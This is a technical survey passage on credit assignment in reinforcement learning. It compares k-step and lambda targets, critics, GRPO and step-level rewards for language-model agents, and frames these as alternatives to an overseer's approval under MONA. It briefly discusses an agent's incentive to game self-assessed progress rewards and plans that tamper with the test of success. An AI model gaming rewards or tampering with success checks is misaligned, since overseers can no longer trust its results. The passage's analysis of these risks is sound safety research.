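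The condition concerns only the top of the ranking, so the scores can be far from the true values elsewhere. It always holds when the error in every action's total is less than half the gap between the best action and the next best. For actions A and B, with true values of 0.60 and 0.50, that means errors below 0.05. This bound is stricter than necessary, since the overseer who overrated both actions by 0.08 exceeds it and still ranks them correctly.

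To test the condition, Wu and colleagues trained small neural networks on a task in which the agent can pay for tools that return noisy evidence before it guesses a hidden answer. Networks rewarded only for the final outcome made choices closest to those of an optimal planner. Other networks were trained to maximize each step's score separately, where the score was the immediate gain in certainty minus the tool's cost. Their choices were closest to those of a rule that looks only one tool call ahead. In every version of the one-step score they tried, the highest-scoring action was sometimes not the best one for the final outcome.

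They then also gave each action credit for later step scores, with a discount raised from 0 to 1. The networks began to agree more with the optimal planner than with the one-step rule at a discount between 0.50 and 0.70. The violations of the condition disappeared from the test cases between 0.90 and 0.95. Adding up the scores helped because each one measured a gain in progress, and without discounting, the gains sum to the expected outcome apart from an amount that the agent's actions can't change. Approval scores that estimate the whole future at every step don't sum this way unless the developer first subtracts the previous estimate from each one.

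## Experiments on simulated prediction and control tasks

The error bounds for $k$-step targets and for imperfect overseers mostly describe worst cases, so they don't show how much the choice of $k$ or $\lambda$ matters on an actual task. Researchers can measure this in a simulation, because they either know the true values or can repeat the task enough times to average out the randomness.

### Prediction when the true values are known

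Kearns and Singh tested their bounds on a ring of five states. At each step the agent moves one state clockwise with probability 0.95 and otherwise stays where it is. One state gives a reward of 1, its neighbour gives $-1$, and the other three give nothing. The agent makes no decisions, so the learner only predicts the discounted return from each state, with $\gamma = 0.98$. Each phase used 40 new episodes from every state. They tried seven values of $k$ between 1 and 100 and averaged the results over 5,000 runs.

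With a larger $k$ the error fell faster at first but levelled off at a higher value, as the bound predicts. Kearns and Singh then used the seven learning curves to construct a schedule for $k$. At each level of error, the learner used the $k$ whose curve had fallen most steeply from there. The schedule started with large values of $k$, moved to small ones, and beat every fixed $k$ they had tried. But constructing it required the true values and the finished learning curves for the same problem, which a learner doesn't have when it faces a new task.

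Singh and Dayan had already conjectured some of these findings in *Analytical Mean Squared Error Curves in Temporal Difference Learning*. They derived equations for how the bias and variance of value estimates change after each episode, so they could compute the expected error without simulation. The equations assume a separate value estimate for each state and a reward only at the end of an episode. For a random walk over 19 states, the computed curve agreed to four decimal places with the average of more than three million simulated runs. For one walk over five states, the average of 15 million runs still didn't match the computed curve, because a few runs had very large errors, the largest above 200,000.

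On the 19-state walk, the best $\lambda$ changed substantially with the number of episodes. In a second problem, where each episode returned to the same states many times, the best initial $\lambda$ was high if the first estimates were far off and low if they were close. Singh and Dayan expected the best $\lambda$ to fall to zero once the bias had gone, but it levelled off above zero. They suggested that a higher $\lambda$ allows a larger step size, which is how far each update moves the estimate towards its target. They also found that choosing $\lambda$ carefully made little difference after the first few episodes, provided the step size was good. (They calculated their step sizes from complete knowledge of the problem, so this is a generous proviso.)

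That last result probably doesn't apply to an overseer who never changes their mind, because the choice of $\lambda$ then matters for as long as training uses their judgment.

### How errors spread, and when Monte Carlo overtakes

When each state has its own value, the estimates can become exact. A neural network gives similar values to similar states, which can cause errors that more data won't remove. In *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates*, Penedones, Riquelme and colleagues demonstrate this on a map of two rooms separated by a solid wall. The upper room has no reward and no exit, so its true value is zero everywhere. The network overestimates the points just above the wall because they are close to valuable points just below it. With Monte Carlo targets, this error stays in a narrow strip along the wall, but temporal-difference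 targets for points further up use the estimates in that strip, so the error spreads far into the room.

We can estimate when Monte Carlo overtakes in the small problem described at the start, where several early states all lead through the same later states to one random reward. Suppose there are $m$ early states, the reward has variance $\sigma^2$, and the network is always wrong by $b$ at a shared state. After $N$ episodes in total, the mean squared errors at an early state that leads through it are roughly

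$$\text{Monte Carlo: } \frac{m\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad \text{temporal difference: } b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

and they are equal at $N = (m-1)\sigma^2/b^2$. (This formula is a new derivation from the paper's set-up.) With ten early states, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $b = 0.08$, the crossover comes after about 352 episodes, or 35 for each early state. With the same variance and bias, outcomes overtook an overseer after about 39 episodes. A critic that cannot represent the right answer therefore behaves much like an overseer who never learns.

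Penedones and colleagues looked for this crossover in a set of two-dimensional mazes, where an agent moved at random and earned a reward inside certain regions. They used between 5 and 100 training episodes. In most of the mazes, Monte Carlo did worse than temporal-difference learning with few episodes and better with many. They also tested four Atari video games, where the state is a stack of screen images. Temporal-difference learning did well on these at every amount of data they tried, and they suggest that Monte Carlo might need an extremely large number of episodes to overtake it.

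Their adaptive method, described earlier, accepts a temporal-difference target only if it falls inside an interval based on Monte Carlo returns. To build a 95 per cent interval for each state, it trains three networks on the returns and measures how much they disagree. In the mazes, it performed about as well as temporal-difference learning when data were scarce and nearly as well as Monte Carlo when data were plentiful. A fixed $\lambda$ was less reliable. A value of 0.75 was competitive with the adaptive method in the mazes where errors spread most, but was always the worst setting in the Atari games.

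In the Atari games, the adaptive method did about as well as plain temporal-difference learning. Penedones and colleagues think this may be because the intervals were so wide that almost every target fell inside them. An interval can also be wrong, in which case the method replaces good estimates with bad ones.

### Sweeps of lambda and the discount in control tasks

Schulman and colleagues measured control performance directly by training agents with different values of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ and comparing the rewards they earned. The first task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. In the others, simulated robots had to walk on two legs, walk on four, or stand up from lying on their backs.

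| Task | Runs | Best discount $\gamma$ | Best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 21 | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Walking on two legs | 9 | 0.99 to 0.995 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Walking on four legs | 5 | fixed at 0.995 | 0.96 |
| Standing up | 5 | fixed at 0.995 | 0.96 and 1 about equal |

The last two tasks took more computing time, so Schulman and colleagues compared only a few settings on them. In the rest of the table, the best results come at intermediate values of both parameters, as expected.

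The critic still estimates most of the future rewards at the best values of $\lambda$, even though these values are close to 1. In the robot tasks, each step lasts a hundredth of a second, so the average target at $\lambda = 0.96$ includes 25 steps of actual rewards, or a quarter of a second, in episodes that can last 20 seconds.

Schulman and colleagues found that $\lambda = 0$ gave too much bias and performed poorly. MONA is close to that setting, so this result is a warning for it, but a limited one because their critic started with no knowledge of the task, while an overseer may know a good deal about it before training. Schulman and colleagues also mention other researchers who got one-step methods to work on simpler control problems with careful tuning.

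Settings from this period are still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives $\lambda = 0.95$ as a common starting point. This can be far too low for long episodes with a single reward at the end. At $\lambda = 0.95$ with no discounting, the final reward's effect on a decision 200 steps earlier shrinks to about 0.004 per cent. *Le Critique* (2026) reports a test on language models that write up to 8,192 tokens. The test used a $\lambda$ of about 0.999888, chosen so that the first token of an 8,192-token answer would receive 40 per cent of the final signal. This gave significantly better results than $\lambda = 1$, and a coarse sweep would easily have missed this value.

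In 2015 Schulman and colleagues left open how to adjust $\lambda$ automatically. *Le Critique* still lists adjusting it to the critic's accuracy as future work. Other recent methods adapt something closely related:

- *AdaGamma* (2026) learns a separate discount for each state by comparing the one-step target with the return over several real steps. The discount tends to be larger where the one-step target is a reliable summary of what follows.
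- *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) learns from stored episodes and chooses the number of steps as it goes. Its argument is that a fixed number makes learning over long horizons more stable but can hide the effect of a single crucial action.

Another option is to average targets of several lengths, which also reduces variance, according to *SACn* (2025). Theory is of limited help with the choice. The effect of bootstrapping remains hard to analyse despite strong experimental evidence for it, according to *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026).

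### Agents guided by an imperfect evaluator

In all of these experiments the critic learned alongside the agent. Sun and colleagues instead gave the agent an evaluator that was fixed before training, which is closer to the situation with an overseer. They trained an expert with ordinary reinforcement learning, recorded some of its episodes, and used temporal-difference learning to fit the evaluator, a value function, to the recordings. They then trained a new agent, without the expert, to maximize $k$ steps of real reward plus the evaluator's estimate of the remaining reward.

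Sun and colleagues compared this agent with two others. One used $k = 1$, which is an existing imitation learning method with essentially the same objective as MONA. The other used ordinary reinforcement learning without the evaluator. They averaged each result over 25 runs and tuned only $k$.

The first group of tasks had a few discrete actions and no reward until the agent succeeded. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum, values of $k$ above 1 did much better than $k = 1$. Sun and colleagues also shortened the episodes to 200 steps, which made an agent acting at random even less likely to find the reward. With these shorter episodes, agents with $k = 50$ and $k = 100$ clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, $k = 1$ already did well on average. Sun and colleagues prefer $k = 10$ because its average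 plus one standard deviation was much higher. This is weak evidence, because that figure also rises when results vary more between runs.

The second group had continuous movements, including a one-legged hopping robot (Hopper) and a swimming one (Swimmer). The agents needed a $k$ of about 20 to 30 per cent of the episode to do well, and with $k = 1$ they learned very little. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the evaluator, which was trained only on the expert's episodes, and these cover a small part of what a robot can do. An untrained agent that keeps falling over is mostly in states the expert never visited.

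For a robot arm that has to reach a target, Cheng and colleagues wrote the evaluator by hand, based mainly on the arm's distance from the target. For four other robots, they trained a network to predict returns and used it as the evaluator. To collect its training data, they ran ordinary reinforcement learning, saved 50 policies at different stages of training, and recorded about 10,000 steps with each. The data therefore included bad, mediocre and good behaviour.

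A lower $\lambda$ makes the agent rely more on the evaluator and shortens its horizon to about $1/(1-\lambda\gamma)$ steps. Each result comes from 30 runs.

| Task | Horizon without evaluator | Horizon with evaluator | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 10 | 2 | Much faster |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 20 | Much faster |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 100 | 50 | Slightly faster |
| Swimmer | 1,000 | 20, rising to 1,000 | Faster, but perhaps a worse final policy |
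| Humanoid (walking) | 100 | 9, rising to 100 | Much faster |

In the reaching task, ordinary reinforcement learning struggled to learn at all. On the other four tasks, Cheng and colleagues let the agents start by copying the actions in the recordings. Copying alone didn't produce a good policy, perhaps because the 50 policies often disagreed about what to do. The evaluator was still useful, which they suggest may be because it scores only states, so disagreements about actions affect it less. If the same is true of people, overseers who would each run a project differently might still agree on which projects are going well.

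Shortening the horizon without an evaluator did not improve on ordinary reinforcement learning that started from the same copied policy. Raising $\lambda$ above 0.98 lowered performance on Hopper, so the agent needed both the evaluator and the short horizon.

Cheng and colleagues tuned the schedule for each task, and in three of the five the best schedule kept $\lambda$ nearly constant, although raising it is better in theory. Training may have ended before the evaluator's bias became the main source of error. The result is mildly encouraging for a developer who wants to keep $\lambda$ low for safety, but it doesn't show that a constant $\lambda$ would be best in a much longer run.

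They also tested a cautious evaluator, which gave the lowest return in the data to states that a second network identified as unlike those in the recordings. This improved the results slightly on HalfCheetah and worsened them on Humanoid and Swimmer. The method did not meet the condition under which Cheng and colleagues proved that caution removes the harm from overrating, so the result is evidence only against this simple version.

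Cheng and colleagues trained agents on 16 video games with varying levels, using the same settings for every game and not letting the agents copy recordings first. The evaluator improved results in half of the games and made little difference in most of the others. They suggest that adjusting $\lambda$ to the quality of the evaluator would help.

The two groups got different results with potential-based shaping over the full horizon, which should leave the best policy unchanged. It did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in the continuous tasks of Sun and colleagues, but worse in those of Cheng and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues say their result is partly because shaping changes the scale of the rewards, to which their learning algorithm is very sensitive.

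Both sets of experiments included Hopper. Sun and colleagues needed a horizon of about 20 to 30 per cent of the episode, while Cheng and colleagues did best with about 20 steps in episodes of up to 1,000, or 2 per cent. The difference may come from the evaluators, since Sun's was trained only on data from an expert and Cheng's on data from 50 policies of varying quality. But the learning algorithms also differed, and nobody has compared the two evaluators under the same algorithm. If the evaluator is the reason, an overseer who has watched many projects fail could safely judge an action much earlier than one who has seen only successes.

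A developer can't use either figure to decide how long to wait before asking a person. Both groups fitted most of their evaluators to the same rewards that the agent later tried to earn, so the errors came mainly from limited data and imperfect fitting. A person can also be wrong about something they have seen hundreds of times, or be misled by a confident description of a bad plan. The rewards in these tasks were also the researchers' measure of success, so any disagreement between evaluator and reward counted as the evaluator's mistake. The simulations support the general claim that better evaluators allow shorter horizons, but researchers would have to study people to learn how large a human overseer's errors are and which actions those errors favour.

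## Experiments on training language models with outcomes, critics and step scores

A language model may write thousands of tokens on a mathematics problem before it gets any reward, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Developers can give every token that final reward, which is a Monte Carlo target. They can also train a critic to estimate, after each token, how likely the final answer is to be correct, or have a person or another model score the intermediate steps. Step scores are the closest of these to approval, although many step scorers have information that an overseer under MONA would not, such as what happened after the action.

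### Comparing answers to the same question

Many current methods have no critic. The best known is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes $G$ answers to the same question, and training compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $G$ rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, every token in a correct answer gets an advantage of $+1.73$ and every token in a wrong one gets $-0.58$.

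The group average serves as a baseline, but it includes the answer's own reward, which breaks the rule that a baseline may not depend on the action. This is harmless, because $R_i - \bar R$ is $(G-1)/G$ times the difference between $R_i$ and the average reward of the other answers. With eight answers, this makes the gradient an eighth smaller and doesn't change its direction. Dividing by $\sigma_R$ matters more, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

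Subtracting the average removes the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others, but not the noise within an answer. If a solution has nine good steps and a mistake in the tenth, all ten get the same negative advantage.

GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is when a small model starts learning tasks with many steps. The model failed in 96.5 per cent of its attempts, and 85.6 per cent of the groups contained no success. If all tasks had been equally hard, about 75 per cent of groups of eight would have had no success, so the successes probably came mostly from the easier tasks. Yet human annotators and a model judge found signs of useful progress in 72.2 per cent of the actions in the failed attempts.

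### Experiments on the critic's bias

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the critic in *VinePPO* by changing only the value estimates in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard method with a critic. The model finishes the problem several times from each intermediate step of a solution, and the share of correct answers becomes the value of that step. This estimate is unbiased but noisy. With nine continuations and a true value of 0.5, it is typically off by 0.17.

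The experiments used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, and models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. The version with fresh continuations did better than ordinary PPO. It matched PPO's results with up to nine times fewer updates and in up to three times less time, even though each update took longer. Kazemnejad and colleagues also checked the critic's estimates against estimates from a much larger number of continuations. The critic was barely better than chance at comparing alternative next steps. Its bias is the harmful kind, because it differs between actions.

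In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) traced another failure to how developers initialize the critic. Long-CoT stands for long chain of thought, the extended reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Developers often start the critic from a reward model, which has been trained to score complete answers. Such a model gives low scores to unfinished text, so the critic's estimate rises as the answer gets longer, whether or not the reasoning is good.

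A bias that depends only on position cancels in a comparison between two tokens that both continue the answer, but not between continuing and stopping. As an invented example, suppose that after a few hundred tokens the model would succeed 50 per cent of the time if it continued and 30 per cent if it stopped and guessed, and that the critic values this position at 0.1. Stopping brings the actual reward at once, so its average advantage is $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$. Continuing leads to more states that the critic undervalues. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the estimate covers only about the next twenty tokens, over which the critic's value might rise by 0.01, so the estimated advantage of continuing is only about 0.01. Stopping therefore looks much better, although it is the worse choice. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the answers did become shorter and performance collapsed.

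Their remedy, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on complete returns from the initial policy, which removes most of the initial bias before policy training begins. During policy training, it uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets and $\lambda = 0.95$ for the policy's advantages. The critic then learns from the final reward even at the first token, while the smaller $\lambda$ keeps the variance of the policy's advantages lower.

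Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *VAPO*. They made the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the length $l$ of the answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

so the average target covers a twentieth of the answer. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters and tested it on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American competition for strong school students.

| Version | Score on AIME 2024 (%) |
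|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without the length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45 |
| Without separate values of $\lambda$ | 33 |
| Without training the critic first | 11 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

Training the critic first made the largest difference. With these repairs, the method with a critic scored higher than DAPO, a strong group-relative method that scored 50 with the same base model.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* by setting $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to 1. The advantage is then the final reward minus the critic's estimate for the current state. The critic is only a baseline, so its errors can add variance but not bias. Their model, also with 32 billion parameters, scored 48.1 on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's model of the same size, trained with a group-relative method for about ten times as many steps, scored 47.0. VAPO's higher score doesn't prove that a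 $\lambda$ below 1 is better, because the two projects also differed in training data and other settings.

*Le Critique* (2026) uses a $\lambda$ of about 0.999888, which is much closer to 1 than VAPO's. For an answer of 8,192 tokens, VAPO's rule gives about 0.9976. This corresponds to an average target length of roughly 410 tokens, compared with about 8,900 for *Le Critique*. The 2026 methods for agents and long texts discussed below don't train a critic. When they use the final outcome, they spread it evenly over the tokens, much as $\lambda = 1$ would.

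An overseer could have the same bias that Yuan and colleagues corrected in the critic. An overseer who marks down every unfinished project would encourage an agent to finish early, even if they ranked finished projects correctly. A developer could check for this bias by comparing the overseer's average rating at each stage of the work with the average outcome.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

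Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of step scores and outcomes in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, training models on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Training on outcomes gave about as many correct answers as training on steps, with much less labelling, but correct reasoning required either step labels or a learned reward model that imitated them. Their best methods reduced the share of wrong answers from the previous best of 16.8 per cent to 12.7 per cent. Among solutions with a correct answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent.

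In outcome training, a solution with two mistakes that cancel each other out gets the same reward as a sound one, and averaging more outcomes doesn't change that.

Step labels also contain errors, which depend on the labels' source. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on the Qwen team, 2025) compares labels from people, from a language model acting as a judge, and from rollouts. In the rollout method, a model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the label depends on whether it reaches the correct answer. Scorers trained on human labels were best at finding the first wrong step in a solution, even though there were fewest of these labels, and scorers trained on rollouts were worst.

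This result need not contradict *VinePPO*, where rollouts gave better training than the critic, because the two studies addressed different questions. Rollouts measure how likely the model that finishes the solution is to succeed from a given step. A wrong step therefore gets a good label if that model often corrects it, and a correct step gets a bad label if the model often fails afterward. This chance of success is the right quantity for the policy gradient, provided that the agent's own policy finishes the solution, but it is a poor guide to whether the step is correct. An overseer likewise has to choose between rating how likely the agent is to succeed after an action and rating whether the action itself is sound.

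The Qwen team improved the labels by keeping only the examples on which rollouts and the model judge agreed. It also warned that a step scorer can do well on a popular test if it tolerates bad reasoning that leads to a correct answer. In this test, the scorer picks the best of several complete solutions, and its choice counts as right if the solution has the correct answer. Many scorers gave their lowest score to the final step, which suggests that they had partly shifted from scoring steps to scoring outcomes.

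### Whether variance explains the weakness of outcome rewards

Long texts have no single correct answer to check against, so even the outcome reward is a judgment. In *Breaking the Long Horizon*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained models to write research reports of three to six sections. For outcome training, a Gemini model gave each report one overall score. For step training, the same model scored each section for fit with the title, coherence with the text so far and relevance to the question. They then compared eight candidates for the same section, all following the same earlier text.

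On DeepResearch Bench, a test of report writing, an untrained model with 8 billion parameters scored 29.5 out of 100. It scored 33.4 after outcome training and 35.6 after step training. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the scores were 35.9, 36.0 and 38.8.

Xu and colleagues argue that outcome rewards do worse because the model gets credit or blame for each section based partly on how the others turned out. The outcome method trains every section on the sum of all the sections' scores. They call the other sections' scores in that sum "cross-segment interference" and consider it a structural flaw rather than noise that averaging could remove.

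To test this, they trained another version that scored each section but gave every section the total as its reward. They report enlarging the group of candidates to reduce the variance. This version reached 34.2, higher than outcome training but lower than step training. They concluded that variance alone does not explain the gap.

The test doesn't establish this, because the interference consists of parts that the theory already covers. The model writes the earlier sections before section $t$, so their scores can't depend on what it writes there. They act like a baseline and average to zero in the gradient:

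$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\sum_j r_j\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big(r_t + \sum_{j>t} r_j\Big)\Big]$$

where $y_t$ is the section and $s_t$ is everything before it. The earlier scores add only variance. The later scores add variance too, but they also contain the real effect of this section on the ones that follow, such as a definition that makes the next section easier to write. Step training ignores this effect, so it removes noise and may add bias. Xu and colleagues themselves treat the interference as a source of variance in their appendix.

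With enough samples, training on the total would therefore recover the correct gradient for the total. The number needed depends on how the scores vary. If a report has four sections with independent and equally variable scores, the total has four times the variance of one section's score, so the developer needs about 32 candidates to match the precision of eight candidates scored on one section.

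It is unclear how many candidates the test used. Xu and colleagues say they raised the group size to match the number of sections in a report, but the reports average 4.2 sections, fewer than the usual eight candidates. They never state the enlarged size, and their lists of settings all show eight. The 1.4-point difference is also small for a comparison without repeated training runs. In another of their experiments, moving from six segments to eight lowered the score from 37.0 to 33.2.

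Their theory also covers reports whose sections are all good or bad together, which makes the variance of the total grow with the square of the number of sections. This apparent worst case is harmless in GRPO if the scores rise and fall together perfectly, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the total and the section's own score give identical advantages.

A more informative test would be to repeat the training with 8, 16, 32 and 64 candidates and see whether the gap shrinks. Removing only the earlier scores from the total would also help, since this lowers the variance without changing the average gradient.

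The size of the improvement is also in some doubt, because the Gemini model that supplied the rewards also graded the results. With a different grader, the gap between outcome and step training for the smaller model fell from 2.2 points to 1.2. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn of this problem in general in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks. They find that when outcomes are uninformative, developers produce step signals for both training and evaluation, and the two kinds of signal may share the same assumptions about progress.

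Three people also ranked the reports without knowing which model had written them. Xu and colleagues give average ranks of 1.84 for step training, 2.41 for outcome training and 2.72 for the untrained model. These can't all be right, because the average ranks of three models must add up to 6 and these add up to 6.97. The paper also gives win rates, with step training beating outcome training in 56 per cent of comparisons, and these imply average ranks of 1.84, 2.00 and 2.16. People preferred the reports from step training, but by less than the published ranks suggest.

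### Adding step signals to verified outcomes

For agents that search the web or use other tools, several 2026 methods keep the verified outcome as a reward and add a signal for each step. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, get this signal from a frozen copy of the untrained model. After every tool call, the copy computes how probable the correct answer is, given everything the agent has seen so far. Let $g_k$ be the remaining gap after $k$ calls, meaning the average negative log-probability of the correct answer's tokens plus a small constant. The credit for the next call is then

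$$V(S_{k+1}) - V(S_k) = \log\frac{g_k}{g_{k+1}}$$

where $S_k$ is the record after $k$ calls and $V(S_k) = \log(g_0/g_k)$. This is a temporal-difference error with no reward and no discount. A call that halves the gap earns about 0.69. The credits add up to a total that depends only on the first and last states, so useless extra searches can't increase it.

In one example, the agent had to find the former name of the company behind a database. Four of its early tool calls produced almost nothing. It then reworded its search and found that "Errplane" had become "InfluxData". That search earned 5.44 of the total 6.62, whereas GRPO would have given every tool call the same advantage.

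Tao and colleagues average the credits of three consecutive calls, giving later ones less weight, because a search may only help once the agent opens a result. They add a fifth of this average to the outcome advantage, and calls near the end also get an extra share of the outcome. With a model of 4 billion parameters, this raised the score on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, from 30.0 with GRPO to 35.6. A larger model improved from 36.4 to 42.6.

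Intermediate settings worked best. When Tao and colleagues varied the number of calls ahead used to compute credit, the smaller model scored 34.7 and 35.6 at moderate settings but only 28.9 at the largest, slightly below GRPO. Giving the step signal too much weight reduced the score to 31.1. One would expect these patterns from a useful but biased estimate, although each result comes from a single training run. Replacing the frozen copy with one that had trained for 200 steps made little difference, with a score of 36.1. A fixed evaluator can thus be good enough, at least when it is given the correct answer. Tao and colleagues restrict their claims to tasks with short answers, because the probability of one particular correct program or essay may mean little.

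Zhang and colleagues wanted a signal that works before the agent has had any success. Before training, a language model writes a checklist for each type of task. During training, an action earns points for revealing relevant information or completing a required operation and loses points if the environment can't execute it. Part of the step reward counts a checklist item every time the agent satisfies it, while the rest counts each item only once so that the agent can't keep earning that part for the same progress. The method then adds the outcome and compares the agent's actions in similar states across different attempts.

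On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a small model trained with this method succeeded 92.0 per cent of the time, compared with 77.9 per cent for GRPO and 54.4 per cent for PPO. The method worked best when the once-only part had 80 per cent of the weight. Using that part alone lowered the success rate to 88.3 per cent.

However, most of the improvement over GRPO doesn't require a checklist. GraphGPO, which combines the attempts into a graph of states and derives credit from the successful attempts, reached 91.7 per cent in the same comparison. The gap between it and the checklist method is within the variation between training runs. Like temporal-difference learning, GraphGPO pools episodes at shared states, which are common in household tasks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the checklist method had a clearer advantage, scoring 78.4 per cent to GraphGPO's 75.5.

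A more cautious way to use a step signal is to let it redistribute the outcome advantage within an episode. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, call their version TASPO. Another language model extracts advice from successful attempts at the same task and checks whether it applies to the attempt under judgment. TASPO then measures how much more likely the agent's own policy would have been to take each action if it had received the advice. This comparison gives each action a weight $w_t$, and the action's advantage becomes

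$$\tilde A_t = w_t\,\hat A, \qquad 1-\epsilon \le w_t \le 1+\epsilon, \qquad \text{average of } w_t = 1$$

Here $\hat A$ is the outcome advantage of the whole attempt and $\epsilon$ is a limit below 1. Well-supported actions get more than the average credit in a successful attempt and less than the average blame in a failed one.

The weights are always positive, so a mistaken step signal can't cause an action to be penalized after a success. A correct step signal can reduce the penalty that a good action receives after a failure, but can't remove it. In the flood year, TASPO would still make the agent less likely to choose the northern supplier, only by a smaller amount. The method therefore limits both the bias that the step signal can add and how much of the luck it can remove.

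The same study compared several uses of step signals on ALFWorld with a model of 3 billion parameters:

| Training signal | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 75.0 |
| Matching the model's own choices when given advice | 28.1 |
| Matching the choices of a model with 32 billion parameters | 83.6 |
| Outcome plus matching its own choices when given advice | 81.7 |
| Outcome, redistributed by TASPO | 87.9 |

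(TASPO averaged 86.3 over three training runs.) The second row seems to be strong evidence against using step signals without outcomes, since the untrained model already succeeded 21.9 per cent of the time. But in the third row, a stronger teacher without any outcome reward gave better results than outcomes alone, so the quality of the judge matters at least as much as the decision to use step signals. Neither row tests approval directly, because in both cases the agent learned to imitate a distribution of choices and did not maximize a rating.

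The quality of the advice also mattered within TASPO, which scored 76.9 per cent with generic advice about the type of task, 81.1 with a similar successful attempt, and 86.3 with advice checked against the attempt itself. The paper leaves the value of $\epsilon$ blank, so readers can't tell how far the weights moved from 1.

A developer can also change the mixture of rewards during training. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. At full weight, each positive assessment adds 0.1 to the outcome reward and each negative one subtracts 0.1. The weight is zero for the first 40 training steps, because the model isn't yet good at making the assessments. It then rises to 1 by step 50, stays there until step 70, and falls back to zero by step 80 so that the assessments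 don't bias the final policy.

The agent has an obvious incentive to cheat, because praising itself at each of 30 steps would earn a reward of 3, while completing the task would earn only 1. The method nevertheless worked well on ALFWorld. A model with 4 billion parameters succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time with GRPO, 91.4 per cent when it also wrote assessments that earned no reward, and 96.9 per cent when the assessments counted towards its reward. Nearly half of the gain therefore came from having the model write down how it was doing. On WebShop the corresponding figures were 71.9, 77.3 and 78.1, so rewarding the assessments added less than a point.

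In theory, too, training should return to outcomes at the end if the evaluator's bias doesn't go away. The low weight at the start is an exception for an evaluator that first has to learn. A human overseer with long experience might not need this warm-up.

| Method | Model | Test | Outcome only | With step signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | BrowseComp-Plus | 30.0 | 35.6 |
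| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld | 77.9 | 92.0 |
| Yang and colleagues (TASPO) | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | ALFWorld | 74.2 | 86.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | ALFWorld | 86.7 | 96.9 |

The models and training settings differ between rows, so the rows can't be compared with each other, but each method improved on GRPO within its own study. All four still reward the final outcome over the whole episode, so they lack MONA's protection against plans that tamper with the test of success.

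### Where the noise comes from

In mathematics, all the variance of the return comes from the model's own choices, as Li showed, and the checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer. If a correct first step is followed by a wrong answer, the model made a mistake in a later step.

*VinePPO* relied on restarting the model from any step of a solution as often as needed, which is impossible in the year-long engineering project. Its results show that fresh outcomes can work better than a poor critic when there are many of them, but they don't address the case of a single outcome.

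Agents with tools seem closer to the supplier case, because they control only part of what happens. Tao and colleagues describe each step of an episode with one probability for the agent's action and another for the tool's response. But they trained their agents on a fixed collection of documents, so a given search returns the same results each time. The agent still lacks information, though it faces hardly any randomness.

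A credit computed after a call returns depends partly on information the agent didn't have when it made the call. In one of their successful examples, the agent had to find the name of a person who managed a suicide-prevention programme for the railways. It opened two plausible pages that didn't contain the name, and these calls got credits of $-1.03$ and $-1.04$. The third page had the name, and opening it got a credit of $6.05$. The first two choices may have been sensible given what the agent knew, and an overseer who rated the calls before the pages opened could have approved all three.

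Groups of attempts don't average out this kind of luck if they all take place in the same world. Suppose a simulator runs the supplier project eight times with the same flood-year weather. Every attempt with the northern supplier fails, and the southern supplier succeeds six times in ten. GRPO will then favour the southern supplier, and would do so just as firmly with 800 attempts. Only projects with different weather can correct the mistake, so the $N$ that matters for this part of the noise is the number of projects. In the experiments on mathematics and household tasks, the noise that the step signals had to remove came mainly from the agent's own later errors and hardly at all from bad luck in the world, which is the noise that an overseer's approval would remove in the supplier case.

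## Experiments that replace outcomes with an overseer's approval

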